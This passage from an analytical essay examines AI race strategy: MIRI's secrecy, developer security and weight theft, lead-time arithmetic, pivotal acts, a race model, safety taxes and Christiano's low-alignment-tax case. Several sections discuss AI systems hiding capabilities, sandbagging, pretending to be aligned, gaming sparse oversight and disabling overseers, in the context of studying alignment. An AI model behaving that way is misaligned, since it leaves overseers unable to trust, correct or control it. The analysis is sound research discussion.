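In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main project in its private research, an attempt to find a new foundation for AI that humans could align, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares was unsure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

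This outcome is weak evidence about whether secrecy was a mistake. The project might have failed just as badly in public, and other MIRI researchers did publish work during those years. Secrecy doesn't seem to have hurt fundraising too badly, since the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020. But the policy also limited what anyone could learn from the failure, because outsiders who might have found the flaw, or avoided repeating it, could not read the research.

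Most of MIRI's other work was still private by default at the end of 2020, but its leaders gradually became more open. When MIRI released the list of six dimensions in 2022, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explained that they had become less sure of the best path and saw more value in candid public discussion. By the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority was broad public communication and policy change. MIRI now had more hope that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development than that anyone would solve alignment in time.

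### Objections to a closed project

A secret project has fewer people to tell it when it is wrong. One commenter on Yudkowsky's list warned that secrecy breeds groupthink, and that each extra person who understands the work might notice that the team is about to do something stupid. Coral supports this point when she tells Amber that people in her own field, computer security, traditionally look together for reasons a new proposal might fail. A closed project can do this internally, but only if it already employs the right critics, whom Yudkowsky considers extremely rare. MIRI's 2018 policy allowed for sharing some findings with other closed safety groups, which would bring in more critics but also more people who could leak the findings.

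Another commenter pointed out that even if the project had excellent security, researchers might resign and take its ideas to a competitor or to their own start-up. A third commenter, lc, thought that government-style screening mostly filters out likely spies and rule-breakers, and does not show whether someone can keep a secret. He suggested that a project could teach and test that skill separately, as governments do.

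Concentration of power is a more serious problem, as Yudkowsky largely accepts. He expects the first aligned AGI to be a limited system that needs constant supervision and could not defend itself against a true superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to keep everyone else from building one, and would hold a veto over every dangerous use of AGI. If they had bad values, they could permanently ruin the future. He gives the example of a civilisation in which 99.9% of thinking beings are computer emulations without civil rights, because someone on Earth decided they were not people. He thinks this could be much worse than extinction.

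His safeguard is to choose leaders who are committed to the common good, but this is weak if nobody outside the project can inspect it or remove the leaders. A government that learned of the project might also try to sabotage it, because it could not tell whether the operators meant well. Whether this danger is worth accepting depends on how likely an open race is to kill everyone. If that is very likely, an unaccountable group with decent intentions may be the better risk. If it is unlikely, the project could create a bigger danger than the one it was meant to prevent.

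Secrecy also makes it hard for donors, researchers and governments to know which project deserves their help. Bensinger replied that an adequate project would probably announce itself loudly, because one of its purposes would be to unite people behind a single effort. It might keep only details such as its security secret. But a reckless project could make the same announcement, and outsiders would have to tell the two apart without seeing the research.

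Government officials might do no better. The commenter lc doubted that the US National Security Agency could run a leading AI laboratory. Its managers can tell whether their staff have broken into a device, but he thought he could pass off his own fumbling with machine learning as groundbreaking research "all damn day".

There is also disagreement about whether the habits of computer security help with alignment at all. *Security Mindset* (2022) argued that several of them do. Its author, who writes as elspood, had been attacking and defending computer systems professionally since 2000. He used to tell software developers that security does not happen by accident, because a system will not resist a particular failure unless someone designs it to, and he expected the same of alignment. In the discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, he said that he was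 drawing parallels between security and alignment and did not regard them as the same problem. He also thought that programmers could one day prove mathematically that software has many of the security properties they want. Another participant expected this to be easier than many parts of alignment.

Quintin Pope's objection that training an AI is unlike defending a system affects only one of the six dimensions. If Pope is right, a project may not need a technical lead with Yudkowsky's kind of alignment mindset. It would still need strong opsec, because people who want to steal an AI are ordinary adversaries.

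### How secure AI developers are in practice

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI developer is usually a model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. A thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth their highest-priority operations. Yudkowsky's "adequate" opsec, which a major government could defeat only with unusual effort, corresponds roughly to level four.

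Developers have aimed for weaker security than this for most of their models. When Anthropic adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not claim to protect the weights against state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic also trains models on Amazon's computers, which Yudkowsky's careful project would refuse to do. In February 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended RAND's fourth security level for a model that could fully automate AI research. It added that one company's security would be much less useful if other developers did not match it. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a single secure project, unless that project is far ahead.

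The best-known thefts have been of information about AI systems and the hardware that runs them, not the weights of a leading model. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of discussions about its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. Yudkowsky's requirements for closure and opsec are meant to prevent such failures. We can't infer from these cases how often developers lose secrets, because a competent spy leaves little evidence to report.

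A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, through "distillation", which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and its figures do not show how much the other models improved as a result. Distillation does not give rivals the original weights or the methods behind them, but it does give them a way to narrow a lead. Securing the servers does not prevent this, because the developer sells access to the answers that rivals copy. A careful project could prevent it by keeping its best model private, though it would then have to pay for its research without selling access to that model.

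## How long a lead is needed and what it is for

Leaks and copying shorten a head start, so a careful project has to allow for them when it works out how long a lead it needs. If safety adds *d* months, using the aligned AGI to end the danger takes *u* months, and leaks let rivals make up *k* months, the lead *L* must satisfy

*L* > *d* + *u* + *k*

### How much delay a lead can cover

Suppose a rival is four years from AGI and a careful project has a 12-month lead, meaning that it reached the rival's present position a year ago. The rival will take 48 months to finish from that position, so the careful project can take up to 60 months without finishing after the rival. Its maximum slowdown is the lead divided by the rival's remaining development time, which is 12/48, or 25%.

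That percentage covers the whole development period, including the year the careful project has already used. If it spent that year working at the rival's pace, it has 48 months to do what would take 36 at that pace, so it can take a third longer over the remaining work.

Leaks and the time needed to use the system quickly reduce the time left for safety. If a project has a 12-month lead, but leaks let the rival make up three months and the project needs six months to use its AGI, only three months remain for safety, about 6% of the rival's 48 months.

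Yudkowsky's minimum delay, 50% or two years, comes to 24 months here, so a one-year lead would cover half of it. The table shows how much of a lead would be left to allow for leaks and for using the system if the delay were only his minimum.

| Rival's remaining time | Smallest delay | Left from a 1-year lead | Left from a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
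| 2 years | 12 months | Nothing | 12 months |
| 4 years | 24 months | 12 months short | Nothing |
| 10 years | 24 months | 12 months short | Nothing |

Yudkowsky's 2017 list gave the necessary lead as more than one year in its summary and two years for "adequate" resources. An introduction to Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* also gives a figure of more than a year, counting ideas that the project has kept unpublished, but includes no calculation. By Yudkowsky's minimum estimate of the extra time a careful project needs, a one-year lead is enough only if the careful and reckless projects diverge less than two years before the reckless one finishes. Even a two-year lead leaves no time to use the AGI if they diverge four years before it finishes.

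### Why finishing first is not enough

In 2022 Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even a leader that had aligned its own AGI would therefore have to use it to stop anyone else from building one that would destroy the world. MIRI calls this use of the first aligned AGI a "pivotal act".

His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend doing this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AGI would have to be.

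MIRI explained the reasoning behind pivotal acts in a 2017 strategy summary, which Rob Bensinger quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's list. MIRI argued that for the long-run future to go well, people would need a stable period to decide what they wanted it to be, because choosing in a hurry would probably lead to terrible mistakes. To reach that period, they would first have to end the danger that somebody might cause a catastrophe with AGI. MIRI thought a new technology could do this, and that the most likely way to develop one in time was to use a limited AGI to automate a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.

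This AGI would be "minimal", with only the abilities it needed to end the danger, since MIRI expected every extra ability to make alignment harder. Building a less capable system would save time, but Bensinger stressed that the developers would still have to make alignment their top priority and build in large safety margins.

Building only the weakest AI that could stop every other developer can save only so much time. Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop them. If a weak system could do it, he thinks, people could probably do it now without one. So even the minimal system would have to be able to kill everyone, and its developers would have to ensure that it did not.

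Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubted that a limited system would be easier to align. In a reply to Bensinger, she compared an AI that learns what a person wants with one that puts a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Designers would have to specify a great many side effects for the strawberry task, even though it sounds simpler, whereas a short mathematical description might capture the idea of an agent's goals. Yudkowsky answered that people's wishes about strange new situations would be much harder to learn, because an AI trained at a safe level would see little evidence of them, and a clever one could fool the people judging it. If Kosoy is right, choosing a limited task might save the careful project little or no time.

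The choice of pivotal act can also add to the delay. Soares imagined a team discovering late in its work that its plan required the AGI to model human psychology in depth, which was too dangerous to allow. The team would have to choose another act and redesign and retrain much of the system for it.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a laboratory planning to shut down its competitors by force would probably alarm them long before it could act. His examples of force included hacking into rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and threatening them until they stopped. Staff who changed jobs would tell other companies about the plan, and those companies would fear for their safety and hurry to build AGI first.

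A rival that sped up out of fear would shorten the lead that the plan depends on. If the rival was 48 months from AGI and finished in 42, a 12-month lead would shrink to six months.

Critch agreed that if the world let other AGI projects continue, one of them would probably cause human extinction. But he did not think this meant the first developer should stop them. He thought a company would probably develop other surprising abilities before it had AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. He also wanted somebody to build devices that could destroy AI hardware in an emergency, provided that AGI developers did not plan them.

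Christiano also rejected the idea that one act had to settle the matter. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that aligned AIs could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, by giving convincing demonstrations of the risk, and by taking up resources that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. A laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, and he thought existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their survival. He expected them to respond much more effectively than Yudkowsky expected. He thought ordinary political influence was a long shot by historical standards, but he gave it a much better chance of working than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

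Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published in June 2022. Several states and companies would each install part of a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that could disable any hardware that appeared to be running a rogue AI. He thought this would frighten people less than one laboratory's plan to do everything itself, because many institutions would each make part of the change.

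In a comment, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such plan was. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. A commenter on Critch's earlier post wrote that supporters of pivotal acts usually doubt that anyone can persuade an institution like the United Nations to act, so "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

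Yudkowsky is right that enforcement means coercion whoever carries it out, but the objection is about who should do it. A police force and a private militia may both break down doors, but the police are accountable to courts and voters. States would have less reason to fear a system they had agreed to and could inspect.

The choice also affects how long the lead must be. If the leader has to stop its rivals with its own AGI, *u* is the time that takes, and the leader cannot start until the AGI exists. Governments can start negotiating years earlier, so much of the time they need does not have to be part of the lead.

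Some people object more generally that single heroic acts never resolve complicated situations. A commenter on the post *pivotal acts means something specific* replied that you can't tell from a general rule like this when a situation is an exception. That is true, but the reply gives no reason to think that AGI is an exception.

### A model of the race

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety rival teams would give up to win. In their model, *n* teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

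A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can gain more by dropping its precautions than it ever could by being better at building AI.

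Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se* to the team, the difference between succeeding itself and letting a rival succeed. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

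*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and with enmity and μ both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead, they have no reason to cut safety.

The researchers then let the teams learn more. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

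| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak drops precautions to make up for it. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader cuts its own precautions if the second-best team is close behind.

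When capability and enmity both matter little, however, full information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% with full information and 78% without it. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

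The case with full information is closest to the argument about leads. If the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, it chooses complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, half that lead is enough, because although the second team could still win by being reckless, it would rather let a safe rival succeed than run such a high risk of disaster.

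A rival that ignored the danger would always drop its precautions, so the leader could stay ahead only with a safety level of Δ or less, however low the enmity was. MIRI's argument is about this kind of rival. If real competitors fear a disaster and can tolerate each other's success, a shorter lead is enough.

The model partly supports MIRI's preference for secrecy, since teams that know less about each other usually take fewer risks. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and they recommend trust-building, joint projects and mergers to reduce enmity. A laboratory that secretly planned a pivotal act might keep its rivals ignorant for a while, then make them much more hostile when they found out.

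These results are of little help in estimating how many months of lead a real project needs, because a team's score has no units of time and every team has the same enmity towards every other. The researchers suggest that a fuller model could vary the enmity, make information uncertain, or follow the race as it unfolds.

### A safety tax that changes with capability

The lead formula uses a single amount for the safety delay, but a project may need much more safety work at some stages than at others. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Safety tax functions* (2024), describes how the effort needed for safety might change as a technology becomes more powerful.

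Some problems, once solved, take little extra effort to solve at larger scales. Builders who know how to use fire-resistant materials, for example, can use them in much larger buildings too. Computer security takes continual effort because new technology keeps giving attackers new ways in. Many problems fall between these two. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but make every message slightly less efficient to send.

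Cotton-Barratt measures the safety tax as total investment in safety divided by total investment in capabilities. At a 10% tax, developers spend one dollar or researcher-month on safety for every ten on capabilities. He expects the tax to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm. The tax typically rises to a peak while researchers are learning how to make the technology safe, then settles at a lower level once they have little left to discover.

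He guesses that whether developers can coordinate to pay for safety depends mostly on how high the safety tax peaks. They should manage fairly easily if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but would need very serious coordination if they had to spend 1,000 times as much on safety as on capabilities. A sudden or long-lasting peak would also make coordination harder, as would a high tax in the long run.

For a project with a limited lead, the timing of safety delays matters as much as their total length. Suppose that AGI takes 48 months of ordinary work, and that safety adds 5% to the first 42 months and 150% to the last six. The delays are then about two months and nine months, which together just fit within a 12-month lead. But if a leak wiped out the lead in the third year, none would be left for the nine-month delay at the end, when the project most needed to be careful.

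A tax in dollars does not translate directly into a delay. Cotton-Barratt suggests adding serial time to the model, since some safety work might be possible only after a system reaches a certain level of capability. A project would need some of its lead left at that point to do this work.

He expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat but not overwhelmingly better than people at intellectual work. AI at a roughly human level would struggle to gather much power of its own or secretly run a leading laboratory. By the time AI was far beyond people, researchers would have had a lot of practice aligning it. In between, AI might automate capabilities research faster than safety research, partly because success in capabilities is easier to measure.

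If this is right, a project that used its whole lead to make its first AGI safe would have no time left for the most dangerous stage. In the scenario MIRI described in 2017, a careful project uses a limited system to end the danger, perhaps before that stage arrives. But a system powerful enough to stop every other developer might already be close to that stage.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the winner can stop everyone else, because the race model ends with the first AI. When two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, the world has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. If the second team also builds an AI with the same precautions, the chance falls to 25%. With five teams at a safety level of 0.2, it falls from 20% to about 0.03% if they all build one. The losing teams might be more careful once the race was over, but a winner that could not influence them at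 all would gain little safety from even a very long lead.

The leading project might protect people without shutting its rivals down. One commenter on Critch's first post suggested that a safe AGI could develop vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attackers, and help states cooperate. The commenter later conceded that safety measures might slow the leader enough for less cautious projects to overtake it, even after it had built the first AGI. Under this plan, the leader would have to stay ahead, or at least close enough to defend against each new system, for as long as dangerous rivals remained.

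The calculation also treats the arrival of AGI as a sharp threshold. On that assumption, a project that needs a 12-month lead but has only 11 fails completely, because the rival's system can kill everyone on the day it is finished. If AI becomes dangerous more gradually, as many researchers in prosaic alignment expect, the missing month would raise the risk but probably not decide the outcome.

Lastly, the rival keeps working at full speed whatever the leader tells it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky mentioned he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and built powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought "Earth was never going to go down that route". He has also argued that an agreement among the leading developers would only postpone the danger, because weaker developers would catch up as chips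 and algorithms improved.

But a careful project needs postponement. If the rival in the first example agreed to take five years instead of four, the project with a 12-month lead could add two years of safety work to its four years of work and still finish at the same time as the rival. That would cover Yudkowsky's minimum delay, but the project would need a further postponement to have time to use its AGI.

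## The prosaic reply that safety can be cheap enough to need no lead

A careful project needs a head start only if its precautions slow it enough for a rival to overtake it. In reply to MIRI, Christiano proposes reducing the alignment tax until ordinary competitors would willingly accept what remains. The low-tax thesis is the claim that this is possible.

### Starting before anyone has an AGI

In November 2016 Christiano gave more than a 10% chance to "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built by scaling up and refining existing methods. One reason was that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required people to understand how thinking works.

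Christiano thought that having such a system to work with might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing the answer. He also argued that not knowing the final design could slow them down only by a limited amount. Researchers can work on the most likely version of an unknown detail, so knowing the right version in advance would speed them up by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely version. If that probability is 25%, the factor is at most four.

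Starting alignment research early can remove the need for a lead. Suppose that building AGI takes four years and working out how to align it takes six. If both begin today, the careful project finishes two years late. If alignment researchers began two years ago and publish their results, no developer has to wait for them, and it does not matter which company is ahead.

Christiano described the alignment methods of 2016 as research projects that nobody could yet turn into working code, and he did not claim to have a solution. He also agreed with MIRI about what would happen if safety continued to put developers at a disadvantage. Developers might all promise to use only weakened systems that they could control, but anyone who broke the promise would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors could quickly overtake the majority who kept it.

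### How cheap is cheap enough

In February 2017 Christiano wrote that he wanted an alignment method to produce systems as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. The method should not require much more data or computing power, or stop developers from using particular techniques. He would count it as a success if the share of resources spent on alignment fell towards zero as systems became more powerful. A fixed alignment cost of $100 million, for instance, would double the price of a $100 million system but add only 1% to the price of a $10 billion one.

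He chose such a strict target partly because the consequences of missing it are hard to predict. A safety method that forbids some training technique is no handicap if the technique proves useless, but could be ruinous if every competitor comes to depend on it.

The 10% figure comes from a looser standard. In Arbital's *ai control on cheap*, Christiano suspected that society could coordinate well enough to cope if aligned AI were "10% more expensive or maybe even twice as expensive". This is an uncalculated guess about what people would tolerate, and it concerns expense rather than time. A developer can sometimes cover a doubled bill by raising more money, but doubling the schedule would delay a four-year project by four years, which is longer than Yudkowsky's minimum.

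Christiano also sketched how developers might keep the overhead small. He imagined an AI that learns from people's approval of its actions. A person might spend several hours, with help from other AIs, carefully judging a decision that the AI made in a minute. But the developer needs these judgements only for training, so the finished system can act at full speed.

The developer can economise on training too. Let *R* be a cheap score, such as how much money the AI earned, and *A* the score from a careful judgement. The AI receives *R* on every trial. On a random fraction ε of trials, the overseer also works out *A*, and the AI receives an extra (*A* − *R*)/ε. Its average reward is then

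*R* + ε × (*A* − *R*)/ε = *A*

On average, the AI learns from the careful judgement, even though the overseer rarely makes one. If a judgement takes 100 times the resources of an ordinary trial, and the overseer makes one in every 1,000 trials, the overhead is 10%. The rewards get noisier as ε shrinks, so this works best when *R* already predicts *A* well. Christiano suggested training a second model to predict *A* and using its predictions in place of *R*.

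The calculation is correct, but the scheme works only if the overseer notices everything the AI can detect about whether an action is good. Otherwise the AI can learn to take actions that only look good. The overseer could also miss rare disasters. If the AI does something catastrophic once in a million trials and the overseer checks one in 1,000, the overseer will catch a catastrophe about once in a billion trials. Christiano accepted that guarding against such errors limits how rarely the overseer can check. He called his argument informal and gave no measurements from a working system.

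### Why nobody would have to finish first

If a 10% overhead fell entirely on the schedule, a careful project whose rival was 48 months from AGI would finish about five months after the rival, compared with 24 months under Yudkowsky's minimum. That is still a delay, but most developers can bear a 10% overhead, and governments can require it without crippling their own industries. A company that refuses saves only 10% and still has to compete with all the developers that accept the overhead.

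Some developer might refuse anyway. MIRI wanted the first aligned AGI to stop such a developer through a pivotal act. Christiano relied instead on what he called the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable one to gain a similar amount of influence. If people with aligned AIs controlled 99% of the world's resources when an unaligned AI appeared with the other 1%, they should be able to keep roughly 99% of the influence. They would not need extra months of lead time to shut down every other project.

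Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument, and he worried about ways it could fail. For example, people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, who also writes about alignment, thought the conflict went deeper, because an AI that respects what its user wants will also respect the user's mistakes, which a ruthless competitor can exploit. Christiano answered that the AI should serve the preferences its user would have on reflection, including the wish to stay in control and to acquire resources whose value the user cannot yet see. In a long exchange, they clarified several terms but did not show that such an AI could keep up with its competitors.

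The assumption also looks doubtful in a war. An unaligned AI does not need food or clean air, so it might release a virus that its human opponents could not use without killing themselves. People would then need defences rather than a copy of the AI's strategy, and those might take a long time to build.

MIRI and Christiano also had different goals. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI would consider it a success to guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built it. A guarantee requires someone to police every developer, whereas Christiano's goal can still be met after a few failures if none is decisive.

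### Whether the scheme would be cheap

Christiano's best-known proposal is "iterated amplification". A person works with several copies of an AI that imitates people, and together they answer harder questions than the person could alone. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole group and repeat the process with copies of the new AI. Christiano hopes that each AI will be more capable than the last and no less aligned.

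Yudkowsky objected that this would take orders of magnitude more resources than building an unaligned system, and that it assumes the aligned parts it is supposed to produce. Christiano has a partial answer to the first objection. He wrote on Arbital that an aligned system only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart could still supervise the training of an efficient one. The slow group of people and AIs would teach the efficient system that customers use.

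The overhead depends on how many lessons the system being trained needs. If each lesson took 10,000 times the resources of an ordinary trial, an overhead of 10% would allow one lesson in every 100,000 trials. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had measured how many lessons a very capable system would need, so both were forecasting. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates amplification as decent on how soon it could be ready, but weaker on cost. That rating is fairly favourable to amplification on the question of leads, though it is only one writer's impression.

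Vanessa Kosoy, who is closer to MIRI's side of this dispute, gave a concrete reason to expect a safe system to need far more resources. A model that learns by imitation has to copy everything people do, including details that don't matter. Its training penalises it for using British spelling where the original was American, just as it does for a factual mistake. A system trained only to get the answer right can ignore the spelling, so it should need far fewer resources. Developers can start with imitation and then train the model on results, as they already do with chatbots. But Kosoy pointed out that the model is then no longer simply imitating people, and loses whatever safety the imitation provided.

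The objection about aligned parts is harder to answer. Using a slow aligned system to train a fast one helps only after somebody has built the slow one. If the first imitator has hidden aims, later rounds could pass them on. Amplification also relies on breaking large judgements into pieces small enough for people to check. Kosoy doubted that this is possible in general. A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line, but following a complicated informal argument may require learning a new way of thinking, which nobody can do from a small fragment. She added that Christiano's later research, on getting an AI to reveal what it knows, had not produced a complete solution even by his own standards. MIRI has not proved that the scheme must fail, and nobody has shown it working on a system more capable than its overseers.

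### Learning from systems that cannot yet kill anyone

Much of the delay that MIRI expects comes from having to get alignment right without useful practice. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that developers must succeed on the first "critical" try, when failure would be fatal, but argued that they can learn something from earlier failures. Researchers could test which methods helped by using small-scale models of alignment going wrong and measures of how well they understood a network's inner workings. A project that has practised this way has less to discover in the final months, when its lead is running out.

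Yudkowsky doubts the lessons will carry over. In reply to Kosoy, he wrote that nobody can solve the problem by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping their good behaviour lasts as they become dangerous. He does not expect a clever theory to work either. He thinks finding a solution would be "impossibly hard" even with practice on weak systems. He wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before it tries again.

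Christiano discussed a possible test in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Researchers could train an AI that sometimes gets a high score by cheating, and have an overseer correct it each time. They would then make the AI gradually more capable, until it could disable the overseer. If it behaved well up to that point and then suddenly attacked, they would have produced a small version of an AI takeover and could try ways to prevent it. Christiano thought they could almost certainly study cheating this way before it became dangerous. He also gave better than even odds that they could study an AI that pretends to be aligned, if such AIs turn out to be a problem.

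He listed ways the plan might fail. People might see the danger demonstrated and still not know how to fix it, so the demonstration would bring only a short delay. An AI might pretend to be aligned without any similar warning in the laboratory. Or a method might work only while the AI was no smarter than the people judging it.

Alfour expected trouble once AIs left the laboratory, because an AI that can take notes on the internet no longer keeps everything it knows in its weights, and tools for reading the weights may miss something important. Christiano asked why this problem would arise at about the same time as the AI became catastrophically dangerous, since otherwise researchers could discover it and adapt. But he accepted that, in principle, an AI using something as simple as pencil and paper could deliberately disempower everyone without representing the plan in its own network.

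Christiano has good reason to say that researchers can study some alignment failures early. But neither side had shown whether the remedies would still work on an AI that can defeat its overseers.

They also disagreed about whether developers would see dangerous abilities coming. Yudkowsky often pictures an AI that hides what it can do. Christiano replied that training constantly favours systems that do impressive things, so it should select against any that hold back. Kosoy saw an exception when developers train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with very little. The AI could deliberately fail in the second field without training ever correcting it.

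### Gradual progress and the last step

Practice on weaker systems helps most if the dangerous ones resemble them. In the same reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that AIs will improve AI research much as people do, getting better at it gradually, with no crucial threshold where a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". Developers would keep training as intelligence rose, so an alignment method would never have to work across one large jump from weak systems to strong ones. They could correct the method with each new generation and do part of the safety work alongside the capabilities work instead of after it.

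A slower transition leaves time for more corrections. Christiano told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that it would probably take between one and five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human workers obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it would take only a month. If each experiment takes a month, researchers can run 36 in succession over three years, but only one if the transition takes a month.

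Christiano based his estimate on the falling cost of AI, which tends to halve in about a year for the same task. This hardly matters while AI does little of the world's work, but once AIs can replace researchers, each halving is like doubling the number of researchers. Three halvings would provide eight times as many for the same money. This supports a transition lasting years rather than decades, but it does not rule out a sudden discovery that makes the transition much shorter.

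In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress in a technology can still have abrupt effects. The first nuclear reactor was already close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it. That reason disappears if an AI can hide everything. The operators might see the weaker AI avoid actions they would object to and conclude that it was well aligned.

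Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that people have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano had already answered this argument. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI useful, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this showed that AI might be different, but gave no reason to believe that it would be.

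Christiano and Yudkowsky once made their disagreement precise enough to test. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. But the test may come too late to help anyone deciding how much of a lead to keep.

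Kosoy showed how smooth progress could still leave developers short of time. Christiano had earlier described AI progress with a curve on which capability *x* grows at a rate of *ax*², reaching infinity after another 1/(*ax*) years. Kosoy suggested that there might be two such curves, one for AI that helps human researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI built to improve itself. If *a* is ten times as large for the second curve, capability does not jump when that curve overtakes the first, but the remaining time might fall from five years to six months. Kosoy has theoretical reasons to expect something like this, but the example itself is not evidence that it will happen.

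Christiano put his disagreements under the heading "Mostly stated without argument". His claim that Yudkowsky was overconfident is easier to defend than his own forecast. Yudkowsky's examples show that small technical steps sometimes have enormous effects, but not that the step to dangerous AI will be one of them.

### The time that a cheap method would still need

Christiano conceded a good deal to MIRI in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He saw a real chance that AI would go from having a large impact to transforming the world within months, and he wrote that no current plan was very likely to work without a lot of iteration. A few months may be too short for that much iteration. He thought it would be much better to begin with a plan that at least looked workable on paper.

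He also expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it until too late. One commenter disagreed with both him and Yudkowsky, arguing that many products will need alignment because nobody can sell a system for running the power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. But as with the chatbot that has to follow instructions, this would force companies to fix only the failures that customers notice.

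Christiano does expect safety to take some time. He told Alfour that if the risks looked significant but fairly subtle, concern about them might delay AI by three to six months. In a typical scenario where things looked bad, he expected a delay of one or two years, about as long as the lead MIRI had asked for. But he expected the leading developers to slow down because evidence of danger had alarmed them, so no single developer would need to be that far ahead.

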